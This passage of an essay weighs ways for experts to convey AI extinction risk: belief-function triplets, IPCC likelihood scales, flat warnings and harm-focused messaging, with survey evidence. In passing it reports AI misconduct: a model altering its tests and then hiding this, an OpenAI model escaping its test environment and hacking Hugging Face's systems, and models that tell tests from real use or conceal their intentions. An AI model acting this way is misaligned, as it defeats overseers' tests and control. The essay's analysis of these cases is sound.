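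The same feature causes trouble with conditional statements, which Pearl regards as the basic building blocks of human knowledge. In the earlier version of Amodei's fork, the risk of disaster is 1% on the right path and 19% on the wrong one. A person who doesn't know which path the world will take should put the risk somewhere between the two. The common way of encoding such rules as belief functions counts disaster as proved only if it would follow on both paths. This gives a Belief of 0.01 × 0.19, or 0.19%, which is lower than the risk on the right path. Many experts state AI risk in this conditional form, so an analyst who encoded their statements this way could badly understate the danger.

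Philippe Smets, who developed the theory further, accepted that people need probabilities to make decisions. *A Belief-Function Based Decision Support System* (2013) describes his model, in which people hold their opinions as belief functions and convert them to probabilities only when they have to act. His conversion, the pignistic transformation, divides ignorance equally among the outcomes it covers, so with two outcomes the probability is C + I/2. Another conversion scales the outcomes' plausibilities so that they add up to 1.

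| Triplet | Lohn's formula | Ignorance divided equally | Plausibilities scaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Die, [1/6, 2/6, 3/6] | 33% | 42% | 44% |
| Elena, [0.25, 0.75, 0] | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Felix, [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] | 25% | 50% | 50% |
| Slight evidence for, none against, [0.15, 0, 0.85] | 100% | 58% | 54% |

Elena's 25% stays the same under every conversion formula because she admits no ignorance. Felix's figure depends entirely on the formula, even though his example was supposed to show the advantage of a triplet. Dividing ignorance equally also makes the answer depend, once again, on how many outcomes a person lists. According to *Decision-Making with Belief Functions* (2018), Smets assumed that people would fix the list before they bet. The same review found no argument for using the scaled plausibilities to make decisions.

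Pearl would have experts report how much the evidence should change a listener's existing opinion. The listener multiplies her initial odds of catastrophe by the ratio of the Plausibility of catastrophe to the Plausibility of no catastrophe. For Felix this ratio is 0.997 / 0.999, or almost exactly 1, so a person who put the risk at 2% before hearing him should leave it at 2%. This is a sensible response to an expert who knows next to nothing. But most laypeople have no existing opinion about superintelligence and are listening to an expert to form one.

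### What the public would hear

Lohn thinks people could adopt Belief and Plausibility easily because they already use the words. Pearl offers some support for this. A person who says "I think it's true, but I'm only 20% sure" wants listeners to take the idea more seriously, even though a 20% probability would mean it is probably false.

This may already be causing confusion about p(doom). A listener who thinks the chance of extinction is 50% might hear an expert say 10%. If 10% is the expert's probability and she trusts him, she should lower her estimate. If he means that his evidence gives 10% support to extinction and none to survival, Pearl's method raises her estimate to about 53%. A journalist could ask the expert which he means.

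Familiar words can also mislead. In everyday English, "plausible" means reasonable to believe, so a headline saying that an expert finds extinction 99.7% plausible would frighten people, when Felix meant only that he couldn't rule it out. Any danger that nobody has studied has a Plausibility of 100%. "Belief" has the opposite problem, since a Belief of 0.1% sounds like confident dismissal. Lohn expects large Plausibility numbers to motivate stronger policy, but if they did so because people mistook them for probabilities, the new terms would have caused the misunderstanding he wants to prevent.

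A picture would probably work better than the terms. Felix could ask people to imagine a thousand cards that would together settle the question. He has turned over four, of which one is marked "catastrophe" and three "no catastrophe", and the other 996 are face down. Most people could understand this and see that he is mainly telling them about his own ignorance. But the cards make the numbers look like a count, and nobody knows how many facts would settle the question of extinction or what share of them Felix has. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly complain that he has replaced one invented number with three. Lohn concedes that using triplets is an attempt "to quantify the unknowable", and that experts may be less accurate with them because they have had more practice with probabilities. He cares more about clear communication than accuracy, but the brief doesn't test whether laypeople find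 triplets clearer.

### The climate panel's two scales

Climate scientists have long had to tell the public both how likely something is and how much they know about it. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews climate research for governments, uses a separate scale for each. Each likelihood term corresponds to a range of probabilities.

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
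| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

Authors rate the evidence as limited, medium or robust, based on its type, amount, quality and consistency, and the agreement as low, medium or high. They then judge how much confidence the two ratings together justify, on a scale from very low to very high that has no percentages. When they use a likelihood term, readers can assume that confidence is high or very high unless the authors say otherwise.

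The panel's 2021 sea level projections show how this works for a severe outcome that scientists understand poorly. With very high emissions, the panel expected a likely rise of 0.63 to 1.01 metres by 2100. It could not rule out a rise approaching two metres, because of deep uncertainty about how ice sheets behave, and it attached low confidence to that figure. Coastal planners therefore learned about the extreme case without being given an unsupported probability.

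On these scales, Elena's estimate would be "unlikely, very high confidence" and Felix's would be "very low confidence" with no likelihood term. This distinguishes them in ordinary words, without the arithmetic of combining triplets. For extinction, though, "unlikely" is too broad because it covers everything from 0 to 33%, which would fit both LeCun's and Hinton's estimates. Experiments have also found that many readers don't take the terms to mean what the IPCC intends. Limited evidence and low agreement would give most statements about extinction low confidence, which laypeople may take to mean that scientists doubt extinction will happen. The IPCC can base most of its findings on physics and decades of measurements, but an AI panel that followed the same rules would have to omit the likelihood from most of its findings.

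### A panel that gives no headline probability

The International AI Safety Report 2026 does roughly that. A large international group of experts, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, wrote it for governments and published it in February 2026. It describes loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with no clear way for people to regain it. According to the report, the systems of the time could not bring this about, but were improving at relevant abilities such as working autonomously. The report also found that models had become better at telling tests from real use, which makes dangerous abilities harder to detect.

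The authors reported disagreement about the likelihood of loss of control instead of giving a figure. Some experts consider it implausible, some consider it likely, and others consider it unlikely but severe enough to deserve attention. The authors traced the disagreement to different expectations about what future systems will be able to do, how they will behave and how people will use them. Reporting the disagreement is honest for a panel whose members hold all of these views, since an average of their estimates might be a number that none of them believed. Explaining it also gives laypeople the reasons experts disagree, which a list of p(doom) estimates leaves out.

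People who want experts to state their probabilities can object that "implausible" and "likely" are as vague as "could". The wording also doesn't show how many experts hold each view, so a view held by a handful can look as common as one held by half the field. And a minister who has read the text still can't tell whether the $50,000 policy is worthwhile. The panel could partly answer this objection by publishing each member's estimate beside the text, with the event and deadline defined, without averaging them.

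The panel's judgement also covers only the systems of its time, and the break-ins by AI agents came about five months after publication.

### Two more questions

Lohn wants policymakers to keep asking experts for probabilities, despite his subtitle, *Quantifying Uncertainty Without Probability*. He also wants them to ask how strong the evidence is that an event will happen, and how strong the evidence is that it won't. This largely answers the Bayesian objection, because the minister still gets a probability for her decision and also learns how strong the evidence behind it is.

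The questions don't require numbers, which avoids most of the trouble with triplets. An expert can say that there is strong evidence on both sides, which a triplet can't express because its parts must add up to 1. She might answer, "The evidence for it is mostly theory, plus models that cheat on tests and agents that have broken into computers. The evidence against it is that no system today could do it and that some experts doubt these methods can go much further. We can't learn much about a superintelligence from either. If you want a number, mine is 10%." This takes about twenty seconds to say, and a listener can follow it without knowing any evidence theory.

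Asking both questions also exposes the common evasion of answering only one. A sceptic does this by saying there is no evidence that AI will kill everyone. That is like seeing three faces of the die without a star and announcing that it has none. If a player reports only that she has seen no star, she may have seen blank faces or she may not have looked. An alarmed expert can make the reverse mistake by treating the lack of proof of safety as evidence of doom.

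Some of the most alarmed experts would deny making this mistake. They think there is strong evidence that a superintelligence built with present methods would kill everyone, and almost none that it wouldn't. In their view, carefully listing what nobody knows makes a known danger sound like an open question.

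## The case for stating the danger flatly

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares want experts to say outright that superintelligence would kill everyone, without attaching a percentage. They made this claim the title of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Yudkowsky founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, and Soares is its president. Soares worked on alignment for years, then turned to warning the public because AI was advancing much faster than research on how to control it.

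In the title *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, "it" means a superintelligence made with methods like today's. In *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?* (2025), an episode of the podcast Clearer Thinking, Soares said that building one any time soon "would be a death sentence". He didn't claim to know when that might happen, and said he could tell a story in which we have two years left and another in which we have twelve. Hiscott (2025), in *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”*, writes that the book's authors see losing control of superhuman AI as the "one easy call".

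### Why they leave out the percentage

Yudkowsky and Soares think superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone. On their view, the total risk in the earlier formula is roughly the chance that somebody builds it, which governments can change. If a minister asks an expert for the total risk before deciding on a ban, the expert's answer already includes a guess about whether she will impose one.

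Yudkowsky therefore prefers "action-conditional doom", the risk under a particular course of action. *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”*, a forum post, reproduces a thread in which he gives this and four other reasons for avoiding the total. People with the same number may have very different ideas of how AI works, as Anna and Boris did. He finds his intuitions too rough to force into numbers without distorting them. Most people have never practised calibration. And he thinks people use the number as "some sort of weird astrological sign", which gets in the way of thinking about the facts behind it. One commenter on the post leaves numbers out of his writing because about half the replies would be about the number.

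Yudkowsky would rather ask experts for the minimum policy necessary and sufficient to prevent extinction than for a probability. An expert who answers "a worldwide ban" has told the public more than one who answers "10%". But other commenters asked which government would carry out the policy, and whether it must leave a risk of 10%, 1%, or zero to count as "preventing" extinction. The second question is hard to answer without going back to probabilities.

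In *A.I.’s Prophet of Doom Wants to Shut It All Down* (2025), a reporter for The New York Times recalls that at their first meeting Yudkowsky put the chance that AI would kill him at 99.5%. If this was the total risk, both terms in the formula must have been at least 99.5%, so Yudkowsky would have thought it almost certain that people would build superintelligence and would have had little reason to campaign for a ban. The figure is consistent with his campaign if he meant the risk once somebody builds it. In *Bentham’s Bulldog is wrong about AI risk*, an alignment researcher at MIRI describes the institute's position as "conditional doom, but also conditional hope".

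### Private alarm and public caution

Soares believes that many experts and politicians are much more worried than they admit. He told Clearer Thinking that Hinton's personal estimate of the danger was closer to 50%, and that Hinton lowered it partly out of respect for colleagues who disagreed. He also contrasted the probabilities that Amodei gives on podcasts with his milder testimony to Congress. If every expert waits for someone else to sound alarmed first, the public hears only the mild version. Soares also avoids the word "risk", arguing that people in a car heading for a cliff wouldn't talk about "gravity risk".

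Hinton is a poor example of this, because adjusting an estimate when well-informed colleagues disagree is a reasonable way to improve it, and he explained in public that he had done so. The complaint about Amodei is more serious if Soares describes the testimony fairly, because lawmakers would have heard a weaker warning than podcast listeners did.

Soares also thinks bluntness works better. In MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025), he describes urging the other guests at a dinner with an elected official to speak their minds. The boldest thing they said was that AI might help Iranians make nuclear material. The official replied that he was more worried about superintelligence wiping humanity out, and that this could begin within three years.

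His other example is SB 1047, a Californian bill that would more or less have required AI companies to file annual safety reports. Soares had advised its drafters to be much more explicit about extinction. After the governor vetoed it, one of the drafters concluded that a milder bill might have passed. Soares thought instead that politicians had found it suspicious for people to warn of a deadly technology and then ask for annual reports. He admits that the veto fits both explanations.

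The response to the book persuaded him more. He and Yudkowsky asked about seven national security professionals for endorsements, and five praised it strongly. But most of the elected officials and people working in AI they approached declined to comment, and a person can recommend a book on an important subject without believing its title. Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* points out that MIRI and its more moderate allies each say what they believe and also happen to think their own message is better publicity. That is a good reason to distrust both sides' anecdotes about what persuades people.

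### "Grown, not crafted"

Soares's argument to lay audiences starts with how companies make AI. Programmers write ordinary software line by line, so they can usually find and correct the line that causes a fault. For a language model, they write only the training process, which gradually adjusts a huge collection of numbers until the model's output improves. Nobody chooses the numbers or knows what most of them do. Soares calls such systems "grown" rather than "crafted". If one tries to escape during a laboratory test, its developers can't trace the attempt to a line of code.

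He then argues that training doesn't reliably produce the goals that developers want. Evolution selected humans for passing on their genes, and a taste for sweet and fatty food helped our ancestors do so. Once people had better technology, they invented Oreos and birth control. Somebody watching those ancestors couldn't have known whether they cared about reproduction itself or only about things that usually led to it, because they would have behaved the same way in either case. Soares thinks a chatbot's helpful behaviour is just as ambiguous. He finds failures more informative, such as when an Anthropic model altered the tests its code was supposed to pass. When users objected, it apologised, then did it again and hid it better.

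The last part relies on instrumental convergence, the idea that almost any goal is easier to achieve with more energy and more computers. So a superintelligence with strange goals would keep building until there was no room for people. It would kill them without malice, as builders kill ants when they put up a skyscraper. Soares doesn't think it would have to be conscious or improve itself recursively. He expects it to hide its intentions until nobody could switch it off, so humanity would not get a second attempt. He therefore wants a global ban on developing superintelligence, enforced by monitoring chips and data centres, though people could keep using today's chatbots.

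"Grown" is a fair description that most people can understand. Soares's claim that nobody can tell what is going on inside the models has been too strong at least since 2026, when Anthropic researchers read some of Claude's unwritten reasoning. But researchers are still far from being able to choose a model's goals.

The comparison with evolution is weaker. The philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog argues in *Against If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies* that the comparison proves little unless the authors address how evolution differs from AI training. For example, developers can inspect a model and retrain it toward a particular goal, which evolution can't do. Soares replies that retraining usually just replaces one set of strange drives with another.

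His treatment of the evidence is also lopsided. If a model's cheating is evidence of strange drives, then a model's not cheating when it had the same chances must be at least slight evidence against them. Good behaviour should count for something in current models, since they are often caught cheating. Soares can reasonably say that it would mean little in a system clever enough to fake it. He compares testing an AI to letting a would-be dictator play ruler of a village for a week, when an ambitious candidate would behave well until he controlled the army. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, complain that the book contains little evidence for the claim in its title. They have a stake in the matter, since critics say their own work endangers the world.

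### Checking the steps

Bentham's Bulldog accepts that superintelligence is dangerous but puts the risk of extinction or permanent disempowerment from misaligned AI at 2.6%. He reaches this figure by multiplying the chances that five safeguards fail:

0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8 = 2.6%

He gives a 90% chance that people eventually build superintelligence, a 30% chance that ordinary training fails to align it, and a 30% chance that better methods fail too. He then gives a 40% chance that no near miss leads people to shut it down and an 80% chance that it can defeat humanity.

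The MIRI researcher accuses him of the "multiple-stage fallacy". Anyone can make an event look unlikely by dividing it into enough steps and giving each a moderate probability. The same trick can make extinction look likely. Assuming a 99% chance of surviving superintelligence in each of the next hundred years gives a 63% chance of extinction, since 1 − 0.99<sup>100</sup> ≈ 0.63. The probabilities of later steps should also take earlier failures into account. If ordinary training fails, alignment is probably harder than people hoped, so better methods are more likely to fail as well.

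This is a good criticism, but it leaves the estimate far from certainty. Raising the chance that better methods fail from 30% to 70% raises the total to only 6%. For extinction to be 90% likely once somebody builds superintelligence, the last four probabilities would have to average about 97%. Yudkowsky and Soares must therefore be almost sure of every step, or think that the list omits other routes to disaster.

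"Everyone dies" is no easier to check than "10%" if neither comes with the reasoning behind it. The MIRI researcher could examine the blogger's 2.6% estimate closely because the blogger had published the steps that led to it. This is a counterexample to what defenders of the flat statement often say, that people can examine an argument but not a number.

### An evening at Harvard

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) measured how an audience responded to the argument. On 11 March 2026, Soares spoke for about 13 minutes at a public book talk at Harvard. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then questioned him for 35 minutes and raised objections, including that language models might understand human values because they learn from human writing. The audience then asked questions for about 13 minutes.

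About 180 people attended, and the researchers could match anonymous surveys from before and after for 89 of them. The main question was how likely AI would be to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" if AI companies proceeded largely unimpeded. Respondents chose one of seven probability ranges, and the researchers treated each answer as the midpoint of its range.

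The median rose from 50% to 70%. The mean rose much less, from 50.5% to 56.9%, because 54 of the 89 people chose the same range both times. Another 29 moved up and six moved down. The middle ranges were 20 points wide, so the median could only stay the same or jump by at least 20 points.

| Familiarity with the arguments | People | Moved up | Moved down | Mean change, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
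| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert, by their own description | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

(One more person had never heard the arguments before.) Average confidence in these answers rose from 2.72 to 3.02 on a five-point scale, and the share who were very or completely confident rose from 17% to 28%. Those with only a little familiarity gained the most confidence, 0.8 points. The share who agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority rose from 93% to 96%, and the share who strongly agreed rose from 73% to 85%.

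The audience had chosen to spend an evening on a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and they were far more worried than AI researchers before it began. Soares, the only speaker, co-wrote both the book and the study, and Kestin, his co-author on the study, moderated. There was no control group, so nobody knows how many people would have changed their answers after an hour of thinking about AI without Soares. Some may have felt pressure to agree with him, although the survey was anonymous. The fall among experts came from two people. Kestin and Soares acknowledge most of these limits. They also surveyed people only on the day, so the changes may not have lasted.

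They interpret the rise in confidence as a sign that people had really updated their beliefs, partly because those who raised their estimates also tended to become more confident in them. But a good sales pitch would also raise both people's estimates and their confidence.

Before the talk, people's estimates did not differ significantly by familiarity with the arguments. Afterward, newcomers were more worried than people who had known the arguments for longer. If newcomers had only been catching up with better-informed people, the two groups should have ended up about equally worried. The newcomers could still be right, and the experts may not have moved because they already knew the arguments. But newcomers had also had the least time to hear what critics say.

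A little more confidence is reasonable for someone who started with a pure guess, and an average of about 3 out of 5 is not extreme. But the MIRI researcher himself thinks that a non-expert who finishes the book as pessimistic as its authors is making a mistake, because nobody should become extremely confident after reading one book on a controversial subject. An hour listening to one of its authors justifies even less confidence. The talk succeeded in getting people to take the danger seriously, but the extra confidence looks more like a failure. A better study would randomly assign half the audience to hear a sceptic such as LeCun instead. If they came out just as confident of the opposite, we could attribute the confidence to the speakers' skill and learn very little about AI from it.

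### What a flat statement leaves out

The main objection to saying "everyone dies" is that it hides how many informed people reject the premises. Scientists say flatly that smoking causes cancer because the question is settled, and a layperson could easily assume that the question of superintelligence is settled too. Shariatmadari (2025), in *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review*, warns readers that the book's authors don't represent the scientific consensus. He also recalls that Yudkowsky once expected nanotechnology to destroy humanity "no later than 2010", though he accepts that someone who repeatedly predicts doom can still be right.

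The MIRI researcher replies that the book makes a claim about AI and doesn't tell readers how confident to be in it. But people normally take an unqualified statement from an expert as a confident one, and Soares encourages this in MIRI's essay by recommending "a voice of authority".

Yudkowsky and Soares can also answer that alarm is common among experts. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a page on the book's website, cites a 2022 survey in which 48% of 738 researchers saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction. Soares suggests asking dismissive people what they know that Nobel laureates and the heads of AI companies don't. Appealing to experts works well against somebody who calls the danger a fringe concern, but it is a poor defence of near certainty, because just over half of those researchers put the chance below 10%. A critic could also put Soares's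 question to him, since he is more certain of catastrophe than Hinton, who is one of those laureates.

His best reply is that people racing to build machines smarter than humans should have to show that it will go well. Many people who reject the book's title could agree with that. But it supports a more modest statement than the title: "This could kill everyone, and nobody has shown that it won't." An expert could say this just as bluntly, and it may be enough to justify a ban.

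Soares would be hiding his opinion if he said only that, since he believes something much stronger. He could say, "I think it would kill everyone, and many researchers who know the arguments think I'm wrong." The second half doesn't weaken his claim, so it isn't the kind of hedging he objects to. Listeners would still have to judge a machine that nobody has built. They can already see chatbots inventing court cases or encouraging people's delusions, which Soares uses as evidence of strange drives. Other experts would start with harms like these because they matter even if superintelligence never arrives.

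## The case for starting with harms people can already see

Some people who want experts to start with lost jobs or harm to children think talk of extinction distracts from those harms. Others think it fails to make anyone act. Critics often make both complaints together, but the two need different evidence and tend to come from different groups. The complaint about distraction appeals mostly to people who think extinction is a fantasy. Many who complain about inaction fear extinction themselves and want the public to press for safeguards.

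### Whether extinction crowds out other worries

In 2023 an editorial in the journal Nature urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar* quotes the editorial to answer it. *Examining popular arguments against AI existential risk*, a philosophical paper, reconstructs the same argument and names among the critics the AI researchers Timnit Gebru and Melanie Mitchell, and Nick Clegg, then a senior executive at Meta. Clegg's inclusion is surprising because other critics accuse technology companies of encouraging talk of extinction for their own benefit.

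Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether talk of existential risk distracts individual readers from AI's present harms. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people, all American except for 1,500 British participants in the second experiment. One group read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity. A second group read about present harms such as bias and misinformation, a third read about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of The New York Times so that the groups' headlines would differ only in content.

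Participants then rated whether AI could cause various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how significant the impact would be. The extinction headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause extinction by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. If the headlines had also distracted readers from present harms, ratings of those harms should have fallen.

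| Rating of present harms | Experiment | Scale | Change after extinction headlines | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

P is the probability of a change at least this large if the headlines had no effect, and the adjustment allows for the number of hypotheses the researchers tested. Only one of the seven changes is a fall. It narrowly missed the usual threshold of 0.05 and didn't reappear in the third experiment, which was larger. A small effect on perceived impact remains possible, but these results fit much better with no distraction than with a serious one. In University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic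 Future Scenarios*, Hoes states the conclusion more cautiously than in her title, saying that discussion of long-term risks doesn't "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present problems.

### Front pages and committee hearings

Critics can reply that they are worried about competition for news coverage and policymakers' time, which survey ratings don't measure. A participant can rate both bias and extinction 9 out of 10, but a newspaper has only one front page, and a parliamentary committee can hold only so many hearings. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that the House of Lords made this version of the argument, warning that apocalyptic concerns must not distract policymakers from more immediate issues. The Lords also accepted that nobody could rule out a catastrophe.

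This is a fair objection to the experiments, which exposed people to a few headlines and questioned them straight afterwards, but the critics have no evidence of their own. They would need to show that coverage of biased hiring software, for example, shrinks when coverage of extinction grows, or that ministers drop one bill to work on another. The existing evidence points weakly the other way. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) examined Google data from August 2021 to September 2025 and found that searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low even after famous warnings. A subject that so few people look up can't have taken much of the public's attention from anything else, although searches are a poor guide to what ministers read.

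Narayanan, who used to make the distraction argument, has publicly said he was wrong. He treats the effect on individual opinion and the effect on policy campaigns as separate worries, and thinks the evidence has supported neither. He believes that since President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, campaigners for AI safety and for AI ethics have often benefited from each other's work, even though they have generally been unwilling to cooperate. This is one observer's judgement, but he had no obvious reason to want this answer.

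The opposite worry, which gets less attention, is that an audience that hears mainly about jobs might come to think of AI as an employment problem and see extinction as something for other people to worry about. Hoes and Gilardi's distraction hypothesis is only that talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms, so their finding that extinction headlines don't reduce concern about bias doesn't rule out that a speech about jobs could reduce concern about extinction.

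### Which messages make people act

Several organisations have tested how the public responds to different messages about AI. Trippenbach and his colleagues come from the Seismic Foundation, Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations. Social Change Lab, a British group that studies social movements, ran a preregistered randomised trial. Two other sources are Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) and FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026).

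| Study | Dates | Participants | Outcome | Behind it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrameWorks Institute | surveys July 2022 to March 2023, published May 2026 | 7,867 American adults | understanding of AI, support for policies | the institute and project partners |
| Trippenbach and colleagues | 20–21 October 2025 | 1,063 Americans | which messages people think would make them act | the three organisations above |
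| Social Change Lab | March 2026 | 3,467 British adults | willingness to act, plus a real petition | a research group funded by foundations and donors |
| Engagious | 28 July to 20 August 2026 | focus groups of conservative and liberal men and women | reactions to a script | no sponsor named |

All of this work predates Coxon's resignation in September 2026, so none of it shows how people respond now that many have heard an insider's warning. The FrameWorks surveys began before ChatGPT existed and tested only messages about bias, so they can't show whether those work better than messages about extinction.

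Trippenbach and colleagues compared 18 messages, three for each of six themes. Respondents saw four random messages at a time and picked the strongest and the weakest as a reason to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. Each person did this 15 times, and each message came up about 3,500 times. A message's score rises when people pick it as the strongest and falls when they pick it as the weakest. Messages about jobs scored highest on average, followed by those about children, and those about existential risk came last.

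This method is good at ranking messages because respondents can't call all of them important. But it doesn't produce an effect size in the usual sense, because there was no control group and no one had to take any action. Respondents had to name the strongest and weakest of four messages even if none of them, or all of them, would have persuaded them to sign a petition. The ranking could therefore stay the same even if all 18 messages became twice as persuasive.

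The abstract also overstates the result by calling existential risk the lowest theme "across all demographics". The paper's results place it second-lowest for some groups and fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24. Each theme's score is based on only three sentences. One message about a chatbot therapist did so badly that it lowered the score of the whole mental health theme, so a few better sentences about extinction might have raised the score for existential risk, though theme mattered more than style in the study.

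Social Change Lab's trial is stronger evidence because it included a real action. On its index of willingness to act, environmental harms scored 100, job losses 58, damage to relationships 38 and human extinction 14. These scores compare the harms with one another and aren't percentages of people who would act. By the end, more than a quarter of participants had signed a real petition for AI regulation, a large share for an online study. But that figure covers the whole sample, so it doesn't show which harm persuaded them.

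Extinction came last in both studies, which used different methods in different countries, and neither organisation had an obvious reason to want that result. Trippenbach and colleagues write that warnings of mortal danger moved them to act themselves. In its funding proposal, Manifund's *How to mobilize people on AI risk experimental message testing*, Social Change Lab promised findings that AI safety campaigners could use immediately. It's therefore reasonable to think extinction is a weak way to open a campaign aimed at the general public.

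It is harder to say what should replace it. Messages about jobs did easily the best in the American test, which included no environmental messages, but came well behind environmental harms in Britain. Worry about jobs also doesn't turn into a movement by itself. Participants in the American focus groups cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected them with politics, because they thought it was up to them to retrain. Boffa, Levi and colleagues (2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy and found widespread pessimism about what AI will do to work, but they also observe that AI hasn't become a strongly polarising issue.

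The harm that worries people most is not necessarily the one they will act on. The Contentious Politics of AI Network's *Monthly contestation updates* (2026) reports Social Change Lab's finding that AI-enabled warfare caused the greatest concern, and infers that warfare is the most likely to lead to protests. But environmental harms ranked highest for willingness to act.

Campaigners sometimes point to turnout instead. About 300 people joined a march for AI safety in London in February 2026, while local campaigns against data centres have filled town halls across the United States. But according to *One year of PauseAI UK*, Pull the Plug, a group that focuses on AI's existing harms, helped organise the march, so its turnout is a poor test of the extinction message alone. People who oppose a data centre also have a local council that can refuse it, and there is no equivalent for superintelligence.

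### Why extinction might score badly

Trippenbach and colleagues offer three psychological explanations. People push away reminders of their own death, underestimate exponential growth, and engage poorly with dangers unconnected to their own lives. The researchers admit that they inferred these explanations from work on other subjects and have no direct experimental evidence about AI.

Fear of death looks like the weakest explanation. Trippenbach and colleagues find that the public responded strongly to reports of teenagers who killed themselves after talking to chatbots, and those reports are about death. *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war, also affected public opinion. Trippenbach and colleagues say this was because people in 1983 knew about Hiroshima and many remembered bombed cities. That explains why nuclear war felt less abstract than an AI takeover, but not why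 viewers didn't push the thought of death away.

Distance from ordinary life seems a better explanation, and it doesn't require the harm to have happened already. *If trying to communicate about AI risks make it vivid* describes a study in which the most compelling story was invented and set in the future, about an identifiable victim of a nerve agent that an AI had designed. The other stories came from news reports. So an expert may be able to hold people's attention with a future danger if she can say who gets hurt and how. That is difficult with superintelligence, since those who fear it most say that nobody can predict how it would kill us, and the details of any story they tell are probably wrong.

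### From a real break-in to a future catastrophe

Engagious used dial tests to look for a way to lead people from present harms to catastrophic ones. Participants in these tests turn a dial up or down as they listen, which shows the researchers which sentences they like. The final script began with jobs, data centres, harm to children and privacy. It then described how an OpenAI model had escaped its test environment and hacked other systems, including those of the company Hugging Face. It turned to catastrophe only after that, and ended with proposals for regulation.

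The first round of groups, in July 2026, had instead heard that catastrophe should be taken seriously because Musk, Altman and Amodei had all warned about it. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't. In August, Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with the Hugging Face incident and reported a "sizable persuasive effect". Most participants hadn't heard of the incident, and many were horrified.

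Engagious gives no group sizes and no figures for the effect. It also made several changes to the script between the rounds, including dropping the claim that AI makes people dumber, which users didn't believe of themselves, and admitting that the danger sounded like science fiction. The second groups may have responded to any of these changes, or may have contained more worried people. This evidence is closer to an experienced campaigner's advice than to an experiment. But the advice is sensible, because it replaces an appeal to authority with an event that listeners can look up.

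It also fits the earlier distinction between risks from present models and risks from future ones. The break-in shows that a developer can lose control of agents it is testing. It is much weaker evidence that a later system would want to kill anyone or be able to, and a speaker who moves from the first claim to the second without saying so overstates what the break-in shows. Job losses give even less support. An AI that did a bookkeeper's work perfectly and obediently would put the bookkeeper out of a job, but this would be evidence of extinction risk only insofar as it showed that AI is becoming more capable.

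Engagious found that participants supported six policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe. These included government testing, compulsory incident reports and a way to switch AI off in a crisis. An expert who wants only these policies may not need to mention extinction. But few people would support a worldwide ban on superintelligence just to protect bookkeepers' jobs or stop a data centre in Pennsylvania, so an expert who thinks a ban is necessary has to explain the extinction risk.

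### Mobilising and informing

How much this research should influence an expert depends on whether she wants to mobilise people, which means getting them to act, or inform them, which means making their beliefs more accurate. A message can do one without the other. For example, a campaign could collect a million signatures by falsely claiming that AI will abolish every job within a year, and a clear explanation of the evidence on superintelligence could give people a sound opinion without leading them to act.

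Trippenbach and colleagues, Social Change Lab and Engagious mainly studied persuasion and action, so their results are useful to a campaigner choosing a slogan. But an expert can't learn from them how to answer a journalist who asks whether AI could kill everyone. The audience then wants to know what the expert thinks, and switching to a more popular subject would leave the question unanswered.

Mobilising people can even depend on misinforming them. Trippenbach and colleagues recommend using the availability heuristic, people's habit of judging how common something is by how easily they can recall an example. They acknowledge that a widely reported suicide can make such deaths seem more common than they are, and consider stories of present harm useful "regardless of how common they may be". One of the scholars interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* warned that a vivid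 story about superintelligence is easy to tell, but that doesn't mean the greatest risk lies there. The same applies to a vivid story about a chatbot and a teenager. Even a true story can mislead people about the odds, so an expert who tells one should say how rare such cases are, or that nobody has counted them.

Anger raises a similar difficulty. It was the only emotion that predicted action in Social Change Lab's trial. The group's researchers had expected this, having already called anger the most obvious ingredient of a movement in Waging Nonviolence (2025). The result doesn't prove that anger makes people act, because people who are quick to act may also be quick to anger. Even if anger does lead to action, angry people need somebody to blame. Blame fits a company that ignored warnings about its chatbot, but it may distort a technical problem that well-meaning researchers don't know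 how to solve.

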